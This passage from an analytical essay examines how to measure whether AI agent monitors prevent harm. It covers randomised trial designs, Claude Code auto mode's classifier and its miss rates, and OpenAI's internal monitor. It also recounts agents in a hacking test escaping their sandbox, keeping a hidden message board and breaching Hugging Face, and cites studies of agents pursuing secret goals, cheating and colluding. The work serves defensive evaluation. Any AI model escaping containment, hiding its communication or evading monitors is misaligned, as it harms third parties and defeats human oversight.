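| Strong antibiotics | 5 for half of the patients, 2 for the other half |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five patients in six, 6 for the sixth |

At least half of the patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two thirds do better on nothing than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who switched from nothing to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, because each switch helped at least as many patients as it hurt, would end up with a treatment that is worse than nothing by the same test. Comparing average outcomes can't produce such a cycle, and here all three averages are 3.5. A company that compared monitors by counting the jobs each one improved or spoiled could make the same mistake as the doctor.

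An average depends on how someone chooses to score each harm, and counting a lost database as 50 spoiled tasks instead of 5 can reverse the conclusion about a monitor. A single net figure also hides which customers were harmed. If a monitor halts an agent halfway through a transfer and a customer's records are lost, that customer gains nothing from another customer's rescued database and may have a claim against the company. The figure also doesn't show whether a monitor needs better detection to prevent more harm or gentler interventions to cause less.

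A company that chooses between monitors by their net effect on harm can also publish the counts used to calculate it. It cannot identify the individual runs that a monitor harmed, but it can count each kind of harm with the monitor on and off, including deleted databases, interrupted transfers, leaked records and unfinished work. Readers who weigh these harms differently can then calculate the net effect themselves.

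## Randomised trials of monitors in live use

A company could measure how much harm a monitor prevents in live use by switching it on for a random half of its agents' sessions and comparing the harm in the two halves. (A session is one sitting of work with an agent and may contain several runs.) No published trial appears to have done this. So far, comparisons with the monitor on and off have taken place in tests, where agents may behave differently. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that models showed signs of recognising a test 100 to 1,000 times more often in traditional alignment evaluations than in ordinary use.

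Live randomisation is feasible. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) reports a 153-day trial on 100 shopping sites that randomly assigned visitors to an AI sales agent, no agent or other options. The trial compared revenue per visitor, so it tested the agent and not a monitor. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft agent that helps security analysts sort reported e-mails. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many real attacks per minute, but this measures detection, not how many account thefts were prevented.

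*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) is the closest randomised comparison of safeguards for agents. Its 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, each supervised an agent through the same scripted day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven overreaching actions. A second group let a model approve routine actions and refer the rest to them, and blocked 53.9%. A third group wrote standing rules in advance and blocked 39.6%.

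The model in the second group referred all seven overreaching actions to every participant, a detection rate of 100%, but participants then approved 46% of them. The day was simulated, so the approvals could not do harm. Yan also added participants to the third group without random assignment, which makes that group's result less certain than the other two.

### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

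Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a much larger study. Claude Code is the company's coding agent, and auto mode replaces most requests for the user's permission with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also checked whether the classifier would have blocked the same commands.

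| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone.

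This is strong evidence that the classifier recognises dangerous commands better than a person who has been clicking through prompts, but it doesn't show how much harm the classifier prevents. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that every participant had the same experience. No comparison group worked with the classifier switched on, so the study resembles a benchmark in which a person and a program judge the same cases.

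The agent hadn't chosen the dangerous commands, so the study can't show how often real agents propose such commands, or how often missing permissions or a backup would have prevented the damage. The classifier stopped 794 more commands than the testers did. If one in ten of those would have caused lasting harm, the classifier would have prevented about 79 more harms than the testers, in sessions that all contained a dangerous command. The testers may also have been less careful than they would be at work because none of their own code was at risk, although they knew that someone was evaluating them.

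### Four designs

Researchers can randomise the monitor itself or the response to its alarms.

| Assigned at random | What the comparison isolates | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor on or off, by session | The monitor's whole effect within a session, with or without an alarm | Effects that spread from one session to another |
| Monitor on or off, by team or customer | The whole effect, including new habits and lessons within the team | Effects that spread between teams |
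| Acting on an alarm or recording it silently | The effect of the intervention in flagged sessions | Effects on sessions without an alarm |
| The delay between alarm and response | The value of lead time | Whether responding is better than never responding |

Assignment by session is the simplest, but an alarm about one agent may lead an engineer to check the others too. Assigning whole teams avoids much of this, as assigning whole wards does in hospitals. The price is a larger trial, because sessions in the same team tend to resemble one another. The number of sessions has to grow by a factor of

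1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of sessions per team and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a team. With 1,000 sessions per team, a correlation of only 0.001 doubles the size of the trial. A company that wants every team to end up with the monitor can switch teams on in random order, as the Saudi hospitals did with their sepsis alerts.

A trial can compare acting on a monitor's alarms with monitoring silently. The monitor watches every session, and when it fires, a random draw determines whether the alarm has any effect. This is the live equivalent of a placebo continuation, with real customers and staff instead of simulated ones. Researchers can also use the silent sessions to identify overdiagnoses and measure lead times.

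The fourth design tests directly whether an earlier response prevents more harm. Suppose a company randomly assigns each after-the-fact alarm to reach engineers immediately, after one minute or after ten minutes, while the agents carry on working. If 3 in 1,000 flagged sessions end in harm with no delay, 3 in 1,000 with a one-minute delay and 8 in 1,000 with a ten-minute delay, then responding one minute sooner prevents no additional harm, but responding ten minutes sooner does. If a monitor fired a minute later but raised fewer false alarms, the company would therefore gain little by replacing it with a faster one. Delaying alarms can only simulate a slower monitor, so the company would have to extrapolate to estimate the benefit of firing earlier than its present monitor does.

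### How many sessions a trial needs

Serious harm is rare, which makes these trials large. If a share p₀ of sessions end in harm without the monitor and p₁ with it, and both are small, the number of sessions needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₀ + p₁) / (p₀ − p₁)².

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real.

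If harm occurs in 1 session in 10,000 and the monitor halves that rate, then p₀ is 0.0001, p₁ is 0.00005, and each group needs about 470,000 sessions. The group without the monitor would have about 47 harms, and the group with it about 24. For a disaster that occurs in one session in a million, each group would need about 47 million sessions.

Randomising only flagged sessions greatly reduces the number of sessions that must be randomised. Suppose the monitor flags 1% of sessions and these contain 80% of the harm. In every million sessions, 10,000 are flagged and 80 of those end in harm, a rate of 0.8%. To halve the total from 100 harms to 50, interventions have to prevent 50 of these 80, which lowers the rate in flagged sessions to 0.3%. According to the formula, a trial to detect this drop needs about 3,450 flagged sessions per group.

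The company would still need about 690,000 sessions to collect 6,900 flagged ones, compared with 940,000 for the other trial. The main saving is in follow-up, because investigators have to find out what happened in only 6,900 sessions instead of 940,000. The result also includes harm caused by the interventions, since interventions occur only in flagged sessions. The trial needs more sessions if the interventions are less effective. If they prevent only half of the harm in flagged sessions, each group needs about 5,900 flagged sessions.

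OpenAI evaluates the safety of its automatic reviewer of agents' actions on synthetic examples because its internal traffic contains too few dangerous ones. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a live monitor that checks an AI system's daily output for fabricated content. The monitor raised no alarms during 26 days of running silently or during the next 12 days, when it could alert a person. Following rules fixed in advance, Wu reported its precision (the share of alarms that are correct) as undefined rather than perfect.

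This was a before-and-after comparison without random assignment, but it revealed a fault that could ruin a randomised trial. On the day the acting mode went live, the monitor's reports listed its verdicts as affecting the system's quality scores, but the verdicts had no effect because the software added them after it had prepared the scoring. In a trial with this fault, both groups would get silent monitoring, and researchers would conclude that acting on alarms is useless. They can guard against this by planting a harmless test case in the acting group and checking that the response arrives.

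### Grading harm and deciding when to stop

People who grade sessions for harm may judge them differently if they know where the monitor was on. An alarm also leads people to damage they would otherwise have missed. Researchers should therefore look for harm equally hard in both groups, over the same period after each session. They can remove alarms and block messages from the logs before grading, as the ovarian cancer trial removed mentions of screening from medical notes. The state of a database or a customer's complaint is often better evidence than the agent's log, and is easier to grade blind.

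Graders disagree even without bias. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers judged how risky 125 agent actions were, and their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Harm that has already happened should be easier to recognise than risk. For a study of added value, *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) recommends having two qualified reviewers work from a fixed codebook, and deciding how large an effect would matter before collecting data.

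When harm is rare, even small grading errors can hide most of a monitor's effect. Suppose graders recognise every real harm but also wrongly mark 1 in 1,000 harmless sessions as harmful. In the trial of all sessions, the measured harm rates would be about 0.110% without the monitor and 0.105% with it, so a monitor that halves harm would appear to reduce it by less than 5%. Each group would need about 6.7 million sessions. In the trial of flagged sessions, the same error would increase the number needed per group only from 3,450 to about 4,100.

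Researchers also need a rule for ending the trial early. A useless monitor has a 5% chance of passing the usual significance test once, but about a 14% chance of passing at least one of five evenly spaced tests. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) warns against optional stopping, which means ending a trial once the results look favourable, and against switching to a more favourable outcome after seeing the data. Researchers can guard against both problems by publishing the outcome, the sample size and the dates of any early tests beforehand, and by requiring much stronger evidence at those tests.

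For example, the trial of flagged sessions is expected to produce about 38 harms. Researchers could check the results once, after 19 harms, and stop only if the difference between the groups has a p-value below 0.001. They would stop if 17 of the 19 harms were in the silent group, but continue if 16 were. They should apply a less demanding rule when the acting group is doing worse, because a company needs less proof to switch off a monitor that seems to be causing harm.

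### The ethics of withholding alarms

In the silent group, a company's software detects a danger to a customer without alerting anyone. If the monitor works as well as the example assumes, interventions would have prevented about 17 of the harms that occur in the trial of flagged sessions, and about 24 of those in the trial of all sessions.

The argument for accepting this drawback is that nobody knows whether acting on the alarms helps. The kidney alerts, for example, did patients no measurable good and may have harmed some. The argument is weaker when the benefit of acting seems clear without a trial, as when a monitor blocks a command to delete a live database with no backup.

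A company can exclude the most serious alarms from the trial and always act on them. It can also limit the group whose alarms are silenced to systems with tested backups, ask customers for consent, and give an independent committee the power to end the trial. A random delay is milder than silencing alarms because every alarm eventually gets a response. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends first running high-risk AI features silently beside existing work. For features that influence what users do, it then recommends a limited rollout with stopping criteria set in advance.

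A trial that leaves out the most serious alarms can't measure the monitor's effect on the worst harms. Replays can fill part of this gap if they match live results as closely as Zhao and colleagues' replays did.

Customers may refuse to take part. The research organisation METR (2026) had this problem in a randomised study of how much AI tools speed up programmers. More and more developers declined to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR judged the resulting data unreliable. In a trial of monitors, the customers with the most to lose might be the most likely to refuse. Researchers can ask for consent before they assign customers to groups, then keep everyone in their assigned group. This makes the comparison fair, but the result applies only to the kind of customer who agreed.

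### Agents and people who know about the monitor

A trial that tells only the monitored group about the monitor can't separate the effect of the warning from the effect of the monitoring. *Interactive Monitoring* (Shan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separated them in a sandbox by giving two groups of agents the same warning that a live monitor might question them. The agents had an ordinary task and a secret second goal, such as leaking a password-like key by e-mail. They achieved the secret goal in 46.0% of runs when no monitor ran, and in 20.7% when a monitor asked them about what it had seen them do.

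Both groups expected questions, so receiving them must explain the difference. Interruption alone doesn't seem to explain it, because stock questions that would suit any agent left the figure at 44.4%. A live trial could copy this design and add a third group with neither a warning nor a monitor. Comparing this group with the one that had a warning but no monitor would give the effect of the warning.

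Telling agents that they are monitored can make their behaviour worse. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, gave 420 teams of agents coding tasks that they couldn't solve honestly, and forbade them to discuss the tasks in the team chat. Half of the teams read that a human auditor reviewed the chat, and those teams wrote twice as many forbidden posts as the others. Perhaps the notice drew the agents' attention to the chat. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a warning generally reduced collusion between agents slightly, but in one condition collusion increased significantly.

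The same coding experiment shows why researchers should assign agents that share a channel to the same trial group. Agents cheated in 62.9% of cases when a scripted teammate stayed silent, 66.2% when it admitted to cheating and 55.7% when it described reporting the problem honestly. A monitor that stops one agent from cheating could therefore change what its unmonitored teammates do.

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people supervised agents on live websites. The form of supervision had a clearer effect on how often problematic actions occurred than on whether people corrected them once they were visible. A trial that starts only when an alarm is raised would miss such an effect.

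Reviewers' workload can also distort a trial. *Oversight Has a Capacity* found in simulations that safety peaked when a guard sent people only some of the actions it could have, because reviewers tire. If a trial silences half of the alarms, its reviewers are fresher than they would be if every alarm reached them, so the trial may exaggerate the monitor's benefit. Randomising whole teams, each with its own reviewers, solves this problem.

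A blocked agent may try to reach the same result another way, so researchers should keep counting harm through the end of the session and afterwards. In *RAIL Guard* (2026), however, none of 31 revised plans switched to another unsafe tool call after safety feedback.

### Lessons from one caught run

Comparing individual runs can miss a benefit of detection. When a monitor catches a run, the company may find and fix the weakness behind it, which protects later runs whether or not they are monitored. Even an overdiagnosis can help in this way. An agent that switches off deletion protection and then restores it does no harm that day, but the company learns from the alarm that agents have permission to switch it off.

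Suppose that agents would destroy ten databases over a year using a forgotten access token. A company switches its monitor on in a random half of sessions, and the first attempt to destroy a database falls in that half. The monitor blocks it, engineers revoke the token, and neither group loses a database. The trial shows no difference in losses, even though the monitor prevented ten, because revoking the token protected both groups.

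The number of losses the monitor averted depends on what would have happened without it. It averted one if the first lost database would have led engineers to the token anyway, but ten if each loss would have looked like an unrelated accident. The benefit is likely to be greatest for harms that people don't notice or can't explain, such as a slow leak of customer records.

Sandbox studies suggest that learning from past incidents can prevent a lot of harm. In *AIR* (2026), a system wrote new safety rules after each incident. Over three rounds of 100 tasks, incidents fell from 54 to 6 to 0 for a coding agent and from 67 to 5 to 2 for an agent controlling a simulated body. The system faced the same tasks in each round, so the study measured only how well it avoided repeating incidents, without testing how it would handle new ones.

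Anthropic used a stricter test for the auto-mode classifier. The safety company Apollo Research shared attacks that had got past the classifier, and Anthropic strengthened it against them. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the strengthened classifier caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

New rules can also do harm. Dai and Wang drew rules from earlier failures and had reviewers compare runs with and without those rules. The rules prevented abnormal behaviour in 129 runs and introduced it in 7, though some of these differences will be due to chance.

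The simplest way to prevent harm with a monitor is to stop using an agent once it has been caught. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) tested this with sequences of 24 simulated banking tasks, in which an attacker chose when to make the agent misbehave. There were 12.00 violations per sequence without a monitor, and 3.81 and 4.71 with two different monitors. The better monitor ended 45 of 48 sequences, after an average of 11.4 tasks. The attacker also attacked less often, in 68% of tasks instead of 99%. A trial that assigned each task separately and restored the agent's access every time would not measure the violations prevented by ending the sequence. Ending a sequence also loses the honest work that the agent would have done in the remaining tasks.

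Randomising by customer can measure the effect of lessons that stay with one customer, but not of a fix that the company makes for everyone, because both groups receive it. Withholding the fix from half the customers would preserve the comparison but leave them exposed to a known danger. The company can instead record which alarm led to each fix, and later replay a sample of sessions in a sandbox with the fix removed. To estimate the monitor's share of the benefit, the company must also judge when it would have found the weakness without the alarm.

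## What companies' records of deployed monitors can show

Companies that run monitors every day have records of real work, and some publish figures from those records. Anthropic has reported how often Claude Code's auto mode makes mistakes, and how much harm the company found in sessions with and without that mode. OpenAI has described the alarms from a monitor of its own coding agents, and has published a timeline of its response when its agents broke into another company's systems. But the companies didn't assign monitors at random, so sessions with and without one may differ in other ways.

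### How auto mode blocks an action

Claude Code lets its agent read and search files without a check. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project folder, where the user can review the changes later. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to auto mode's classifier, a language model.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier with two stages. The first makes a single yes-or-no decision on whether to block an action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, a second stage reads the same record and reasons about it before deciding. Both stages see the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent's explanations therefore can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and hostile text on a web page can't reach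 the classifier.

The run continues after a block. The agent receives the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around it. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the agent has to stop and ask the user.

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
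| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false positives but lets more dangerous actions through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

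The 17% miss rate corresponds to about 9 of 52 actions, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The small sample may matter less than how Anthropic found the actions. They came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed. If those are harder to recognise, the classifier probably misses more than 17% of all dangerous actions. The data also don't show how many of the 52 actions would have caused lasting harm.

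### 6.3% and 2.4%

To find out whether auto mode prevents harm, Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. All came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was, from 0 to 10, and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity grade of 7 meant harm about as serious as deleting rows from a production database.

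Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% involved harm of grade 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with auto mode. The gap held at every severity level. Anthropic takes this as a sign that auto mode leads to fewer harmful actions.

That may be true, but both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and the article doesn't give the number of flagged sessions or total sessions in either mode. The same two percentages could arise if auto mode prevented most of the harm, prevented none of it, or increased it. The table shows invented figures per 1,000 sessions, assuming that the safety system flags every harmful one.

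| | Sessions flagged | Harmful sessions | Harmful share of flagged sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | 160 | 10 | 6.3% |
| Auto mode, if it prevents most harm | 167 | 4 | 2.4% |
| Auto mode, if it makes no difference | 417 | 10 | 2.4% |
| Auto mode, if it adds harm | 625 | 15 | 2.4% |

Auto mode could plausibly lead to more flags. If a blocked command can trigger a review of the session, every unnecessary block adds a harmless session to the flagged group and lowers the share of that group that is harmful. A classifier that blocked more harmless actions would then seem to prevent more harm. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the missing totals, or by grading a random sample of all sessions in each mode.

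Even a random sample would have a second problem, because users or their employers chose the mode. Anthropic advises people to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems. Users who follow this advice put their most dangerous sessions in the manual group. Suppose that 20 in 1,000 production sessions and 1 in 1,000 other sessions end in serious harm, whichever mode is used. If production work makes up 40% of manual sessions and 10% of auto-mode sessions, the two groups have 8.6 and 2.9 harmful sessions per 1,000. The manual rate is about three times as high even though the classifier has no effect. Medical researchers call this confounding by indication, because doctors give different treatments to patients who were already at different risk.

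The bias could also run the other way. Auto mode lets agents work for longer without interruption, and a longer session has more chances to go wrong. Anthropic reports that users of auto mode on its business plans complete about 25% more code changes. If their sessions contain more work, a per-session comparison understates how much safer each hour of work has become.

"Manual approval" isn't necessarily careful, either. Users accept 97% of permission prompts, and nearly half of those who use Claude Code from the command line had written rules that let the agent run almost any command without asking. A fair comparison with these habits would be useful to a company whose engineers share them, but of little use to one whose engineers read every command.

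### Three prevented incidents and a 10% denial rate

Anthropic also describes three actions that auto mode prevented inside the company. In one, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, it tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and had queued deletions that would have interrupted training jobs on hundreds of processors. In the third, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full control of the account.

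All three blocks came before the action ran, but they averted different amounts of harm. The mass deletion is the most convincing case of prevention, because it would have done damage at once unless the agent lacked the necessary permissions. Each job would have lost the work done since it last saved its progress. The harm from the public report would have depended on its contents and on whether anyone found it. The excessive role would have done harm only if someone misused it before an administrator corrected it. Anthropic chose these cases from an unstated number of blocks, so they show that auto mode can stop dangerous actions but not how often it does.

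One customer, the software company Gusto, found that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May included a block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work", but false positives alone could produce the same figure. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block in a session with n checked actions is

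1 − 0.996ⁿ,

which reaches about 10% when n is 26. A coding agent can easily run 26 commands in a sitting.

When dangerous actions are rare, most blocks will be mistakes even with an error rate this low. Suppose 100 of a million checked actions are dangerous. The classifier would block 83 of them, along with about 4,000 harmless ones, so only about 2% of its blocks would be correct. A mistaken block does little harm if the agent quickly finds another way, and stopping the 83 may well justify using the classifier. But a company that counted all 4,083 blocks as prevented incidents would exaggerate the benefit about fiftyfold, or more if some of the 83 were overdiagnoses.

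### OpenAI's monitor of its own coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor that reads the work of coding agents inside the company. According to IT Brief UK, the monitor had covered tens of millions of runs in five months. About 1,000 conversations set off alerts of moderate severity, and many of these came from staff testing the monitor. No real conversation reached the highest level, which is reserved for behaviour such as coherent scheming.

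The review happens within 30 minutes after a run ends, too late to prevent anything the agent did during that run. It can still limit the consequences, for example if staff revoke a leaked password before anyone uses it. SecurityBrief New Zealand notes that a faster system could eventually check actions before they happen.

The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately. This is a useful check, because a monitor that missed what employees could see for themselves would be hard to trust, but it doesn't show that the monitor catches nearly everything. Suppose there were 100 real cases, 30 obvious and 70 subtle, and employees reported 20 of the obvious ones. If the monitor flagged all 30 obvious cases and 14 subtle ones, it would catch 100% of the reported cases but only 44% of all cases.

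The number of reports matters too. If there were 20 reports and the monitor flagged every case, its miss rate could still be as high as 14%, even for cases like those reported. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor misses in real work.

A monitor also adds least in the cases that employees report. People noticed these without help, so the monitor could at most have found them sooner. Any larger benefit must come from cases that only the monitor found. For those, the company would need to know what damage would have followed without the alert and whether the alert changed that outcome.

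To estimate misses, a company can have people inspect a random sample of runs that raised no alarm. The sample has to be large, because if reviewers inspected 3,000 such runs and found nothing, the true rate of missed cases could still be 1 in 1,000. Among 20 million runs, that would be 20,000 missed cases, compared with about 1,000 alerts. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists audits of current internal traffic, recorded incidents and simulated attacks among the tests of the monitor's successor.

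### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. They got out of the test environment through Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages, and used it as a message board to share what they found. OpenAI's technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) give the dates of the alarms and responses.

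| Date | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access. | The leaders of the July response don't learn how significant this is. |
| 27 June | A security tool flags agents scanning the internal network. | Staff trace the activity to the hacking test and advise that it need not stop. |
| 5 July | Artifactory has crashed, and a second alert goes off. | Staff take it offline, revoke the agents' credentials and block the known weakness. |
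| 7–8 July | The tests resume, and agents reach the internet by a new route. | None |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. | Hugging Face detects and ends the intrusion. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was behind it. | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face the next day, as a customer. |
| 19 July | A security tool at OpenAI flags unusual account activity. | OpenAI investigates and begins stopping the tests. |
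| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. | OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible. |

The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, so it would score very well on most measures of timing. But it did not prevent the break-in, because staff let the test continue. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company has since admitted that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

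The break-in still happened after staff intervened on 5 July. Their repairs closed one route and wiped the message board, but by 8 July the agents had found another route and rebuilt the board. The intervention may have delayed the harm by some days. Stopping the test on 27 June might also have only delayed the harm if the test had then resumed with the same agents and a similar repair.

The alert on 19 July came six days after the intrusion ended, so it prevented none of the original damage at Hugging Face. It probably limited the damage at OpenAI, where agents gained administrator access to a research cluster the same day. Its lead time is unclear because Hugging Face had already found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service in its own investigation and might soon have contacted OpenAI.

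OpenAI says that its current monitor, which reads agents' reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The monitor was not running on these tests in July. In its later review, OpenAI used lessons from the incident to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour, so success on the same incident is weak evidence that the monitor would catch the next one.

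OpenAI has since changed the response as well. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds. Those 35 seconds begin when someone decides to intervene, so they cover only the last part of the delay:

time from first sign to halt = time to alarm + time to decide + time to halt.

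noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily counts of the actions investigators reconstructed, which peaked at 7,677 on 11 July. At that day's average pace, the agents would take about 160 actions during a 30-minute decision and three during a 35-second halt. With a day's warning, either delay would have been short enough, but in June staff decided not to halt at all. A 35-second halt would be too slow to prevent a loss like the one at PocketOS, where the agent deleted the database in nine seconds.

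The date when Hugging Face detected the intrusion is uncertain. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the detection happened "earlier this week". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. If the attack ended on 13 July, the detection was on Saturday 11 July. On the first account, at least 71% of the agents' 17,613 actions came before detection. On the second, the share could be as low as 28%. Hugging Face has changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend slowed the response.

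### What moderators and security teams count

Social media companies have dealt for years with the difference between catching violations and preventing harm. One of their measures is the share of removed posts that the company found before any user reported them. Another, which Meta calls prevalence and YouTube calls the violative view rate, is the share of all views that went to forbidden content. Companies estimate this share by checking what people saw in a random sample of views.

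The share of forbidden posts that a platform removes before anyone reports them can change independently of how many forbidden posts users see. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts in a year, 800 of them before a report. The next year, it does the same, and a new filter removes another 9,000 posts from accounts with no followers. The share removed before a report rises from 80% to 98%, but users see as many forbidden posts as before. The extra removals resemble overdiagnoses, because the posts broke the rules but would have had no readers.

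For agents, the share found before a report corresponds to the share of known incidents that a monitor caught before an employee did. Prevalence corresponds to the rate of harm in a random sample of all sessions, whether or not they triggered an alarm. Prevalence is the better measure, but it is harder to obtain for agents. If serious harm occurs in 1 session in 10,000, reviewers would find one case, on average, for every 10,000 sessions they graded. They could do better by grading every flagged session and a random 1 in 100 of the unflagged ones, then counting each harm found in an unflagged session as 100. Even a good estimate of prevalence measures only the harm that occurs with the monitor on, not the harm averted.

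In computer security, the time between a break-in and its detection is often called dwell time. The security company Mandiant publishes a median each year from the intrusions it investigates. A shorter dwell time should give attackers less opportunity to do damage, but the median also falls when attackers change their methods, such as when more of them use ransomware. Ransomware attackers lock a victim's files and demand money, which reveals the break-in, while spies try to stay hidden.

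Suppose investigators find each spying intrusion after 60 days and each ransomware attack after 5. If 60 of one year's 100 intrusions are spying and 40 are ransomware, the median detection time is 60 days. If the numbers are reversed the next year, the median drops to 5 days, even though nobody has become faster at finding either kind. A better detector could even raise the median if it finds a spy who has been in the system for two years and whom the old detector would never have found.

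A company that tracks how quickly it detects agents' mistakes will have the same problem whenever it deploys a new model or gives its agents different work. It should report detection time separately for each kind of failure and decide in advance which events mark the start and end of that time. At OpenAI, agents took over Artifactory on 26 June and an alert went off on 27 June. That counts as detection within a day by the usual definition, but nobody removed the agents from the service until 5 July.

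### Runs just above and below the threshold

Some records can support a fairer comparison without a trial. If a monitor gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100 and blocks at 50, actions that score 49 and 50 are probably much alike, but only the second group gets blocked. The difference in harm between them estimates the effect of blocking:

harm averted per block = harm rate just below the threshold − harm rate just above it.

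If 20 in 1,000 actions scored just below the blocking threshold lead to harm, compared with 12 in 1,000 just above it, blocking prevents 8 harms per 1,000 actions at that score. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. By the sample-size formula for trials, a company would need about 3,900 actions on each side of the threshold to detect this difference, and more to account for risk rising with the score.

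The design assumes that without the block, risk would change smoothly from one score to the next. This assumption fails if another safeguard switches on at the same score, or if agents learn to split a command into pieces that each score 49. As in a trial, investigators also have to look equally hard for harm on both sides of the threshold. Since a block changes what the agent does afterwards, each session should count once, from its first action near the threshold.

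The result applies only to borderline cases. A command to delete a live database might score 98, and there are no similar unblocked commands to compare it with. The design can therefore help a company decide whether to raise or lower its threshold, but it can't measure the monitor's total benefit.

Auto mode's first stage answers yes or no, but the model's probability of answering yes could serve as a score. Crossing that threshold only sends the action to the second stage, which blocks few harmless ones. The company would have to divide the fall in harm by the rise in the share of actions blocked. If harm falls from 0.30% to 0.26% across the threshold while blocks rise from 0 to 5%, then

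effect of a block = 0.04/5 = 0.8%,

or again 8 harms averted per 1,000 blocks. But to detect such a small fall in harm, the company would need about 270,000 actions on each side. The calculation also assumes that the second stage can reduce harm only by blocking.

### Switching customers on at different times

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, while Enterprise customers still had to switch it on themselves. The company could also compare how harm changed in the two groups around that date.

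Suppose serious harm falls from 10 to 7 sessions per 10,000 on the plans that switched, and from 6 to 5 on the Enterprise plan. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

(10 − 7) − (6 − 5) = 2 harms averted per 10,000 sessions.

This method, called difference-in-differences, allows the groups to start at different levels of harm. It assumes that without the new default, harm would have changed by the same amount in both. A company can check whether harm changed by similar amounts in the two groups in earlier months, though that doesn't guarantee it would have continued to. A new model released in August could make the assumption false if small teams adopted it sooner than large companies.

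Users could keep a mode they had already chosen, so the comparison should follow the same rule as intention to screen and group sessions by plan, not by the mode in use. If the new default changed the mode in 40% of sessions, and affected harm only in those, then auto mode averted 2/0.4 = 5 harms per 10,000 sessions that switched. Anthropic stopped charging individual users and teams for the classifier on 7 August, so some may have switched to auto mode a week early. Investigators could leave that week out.

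### Before and after

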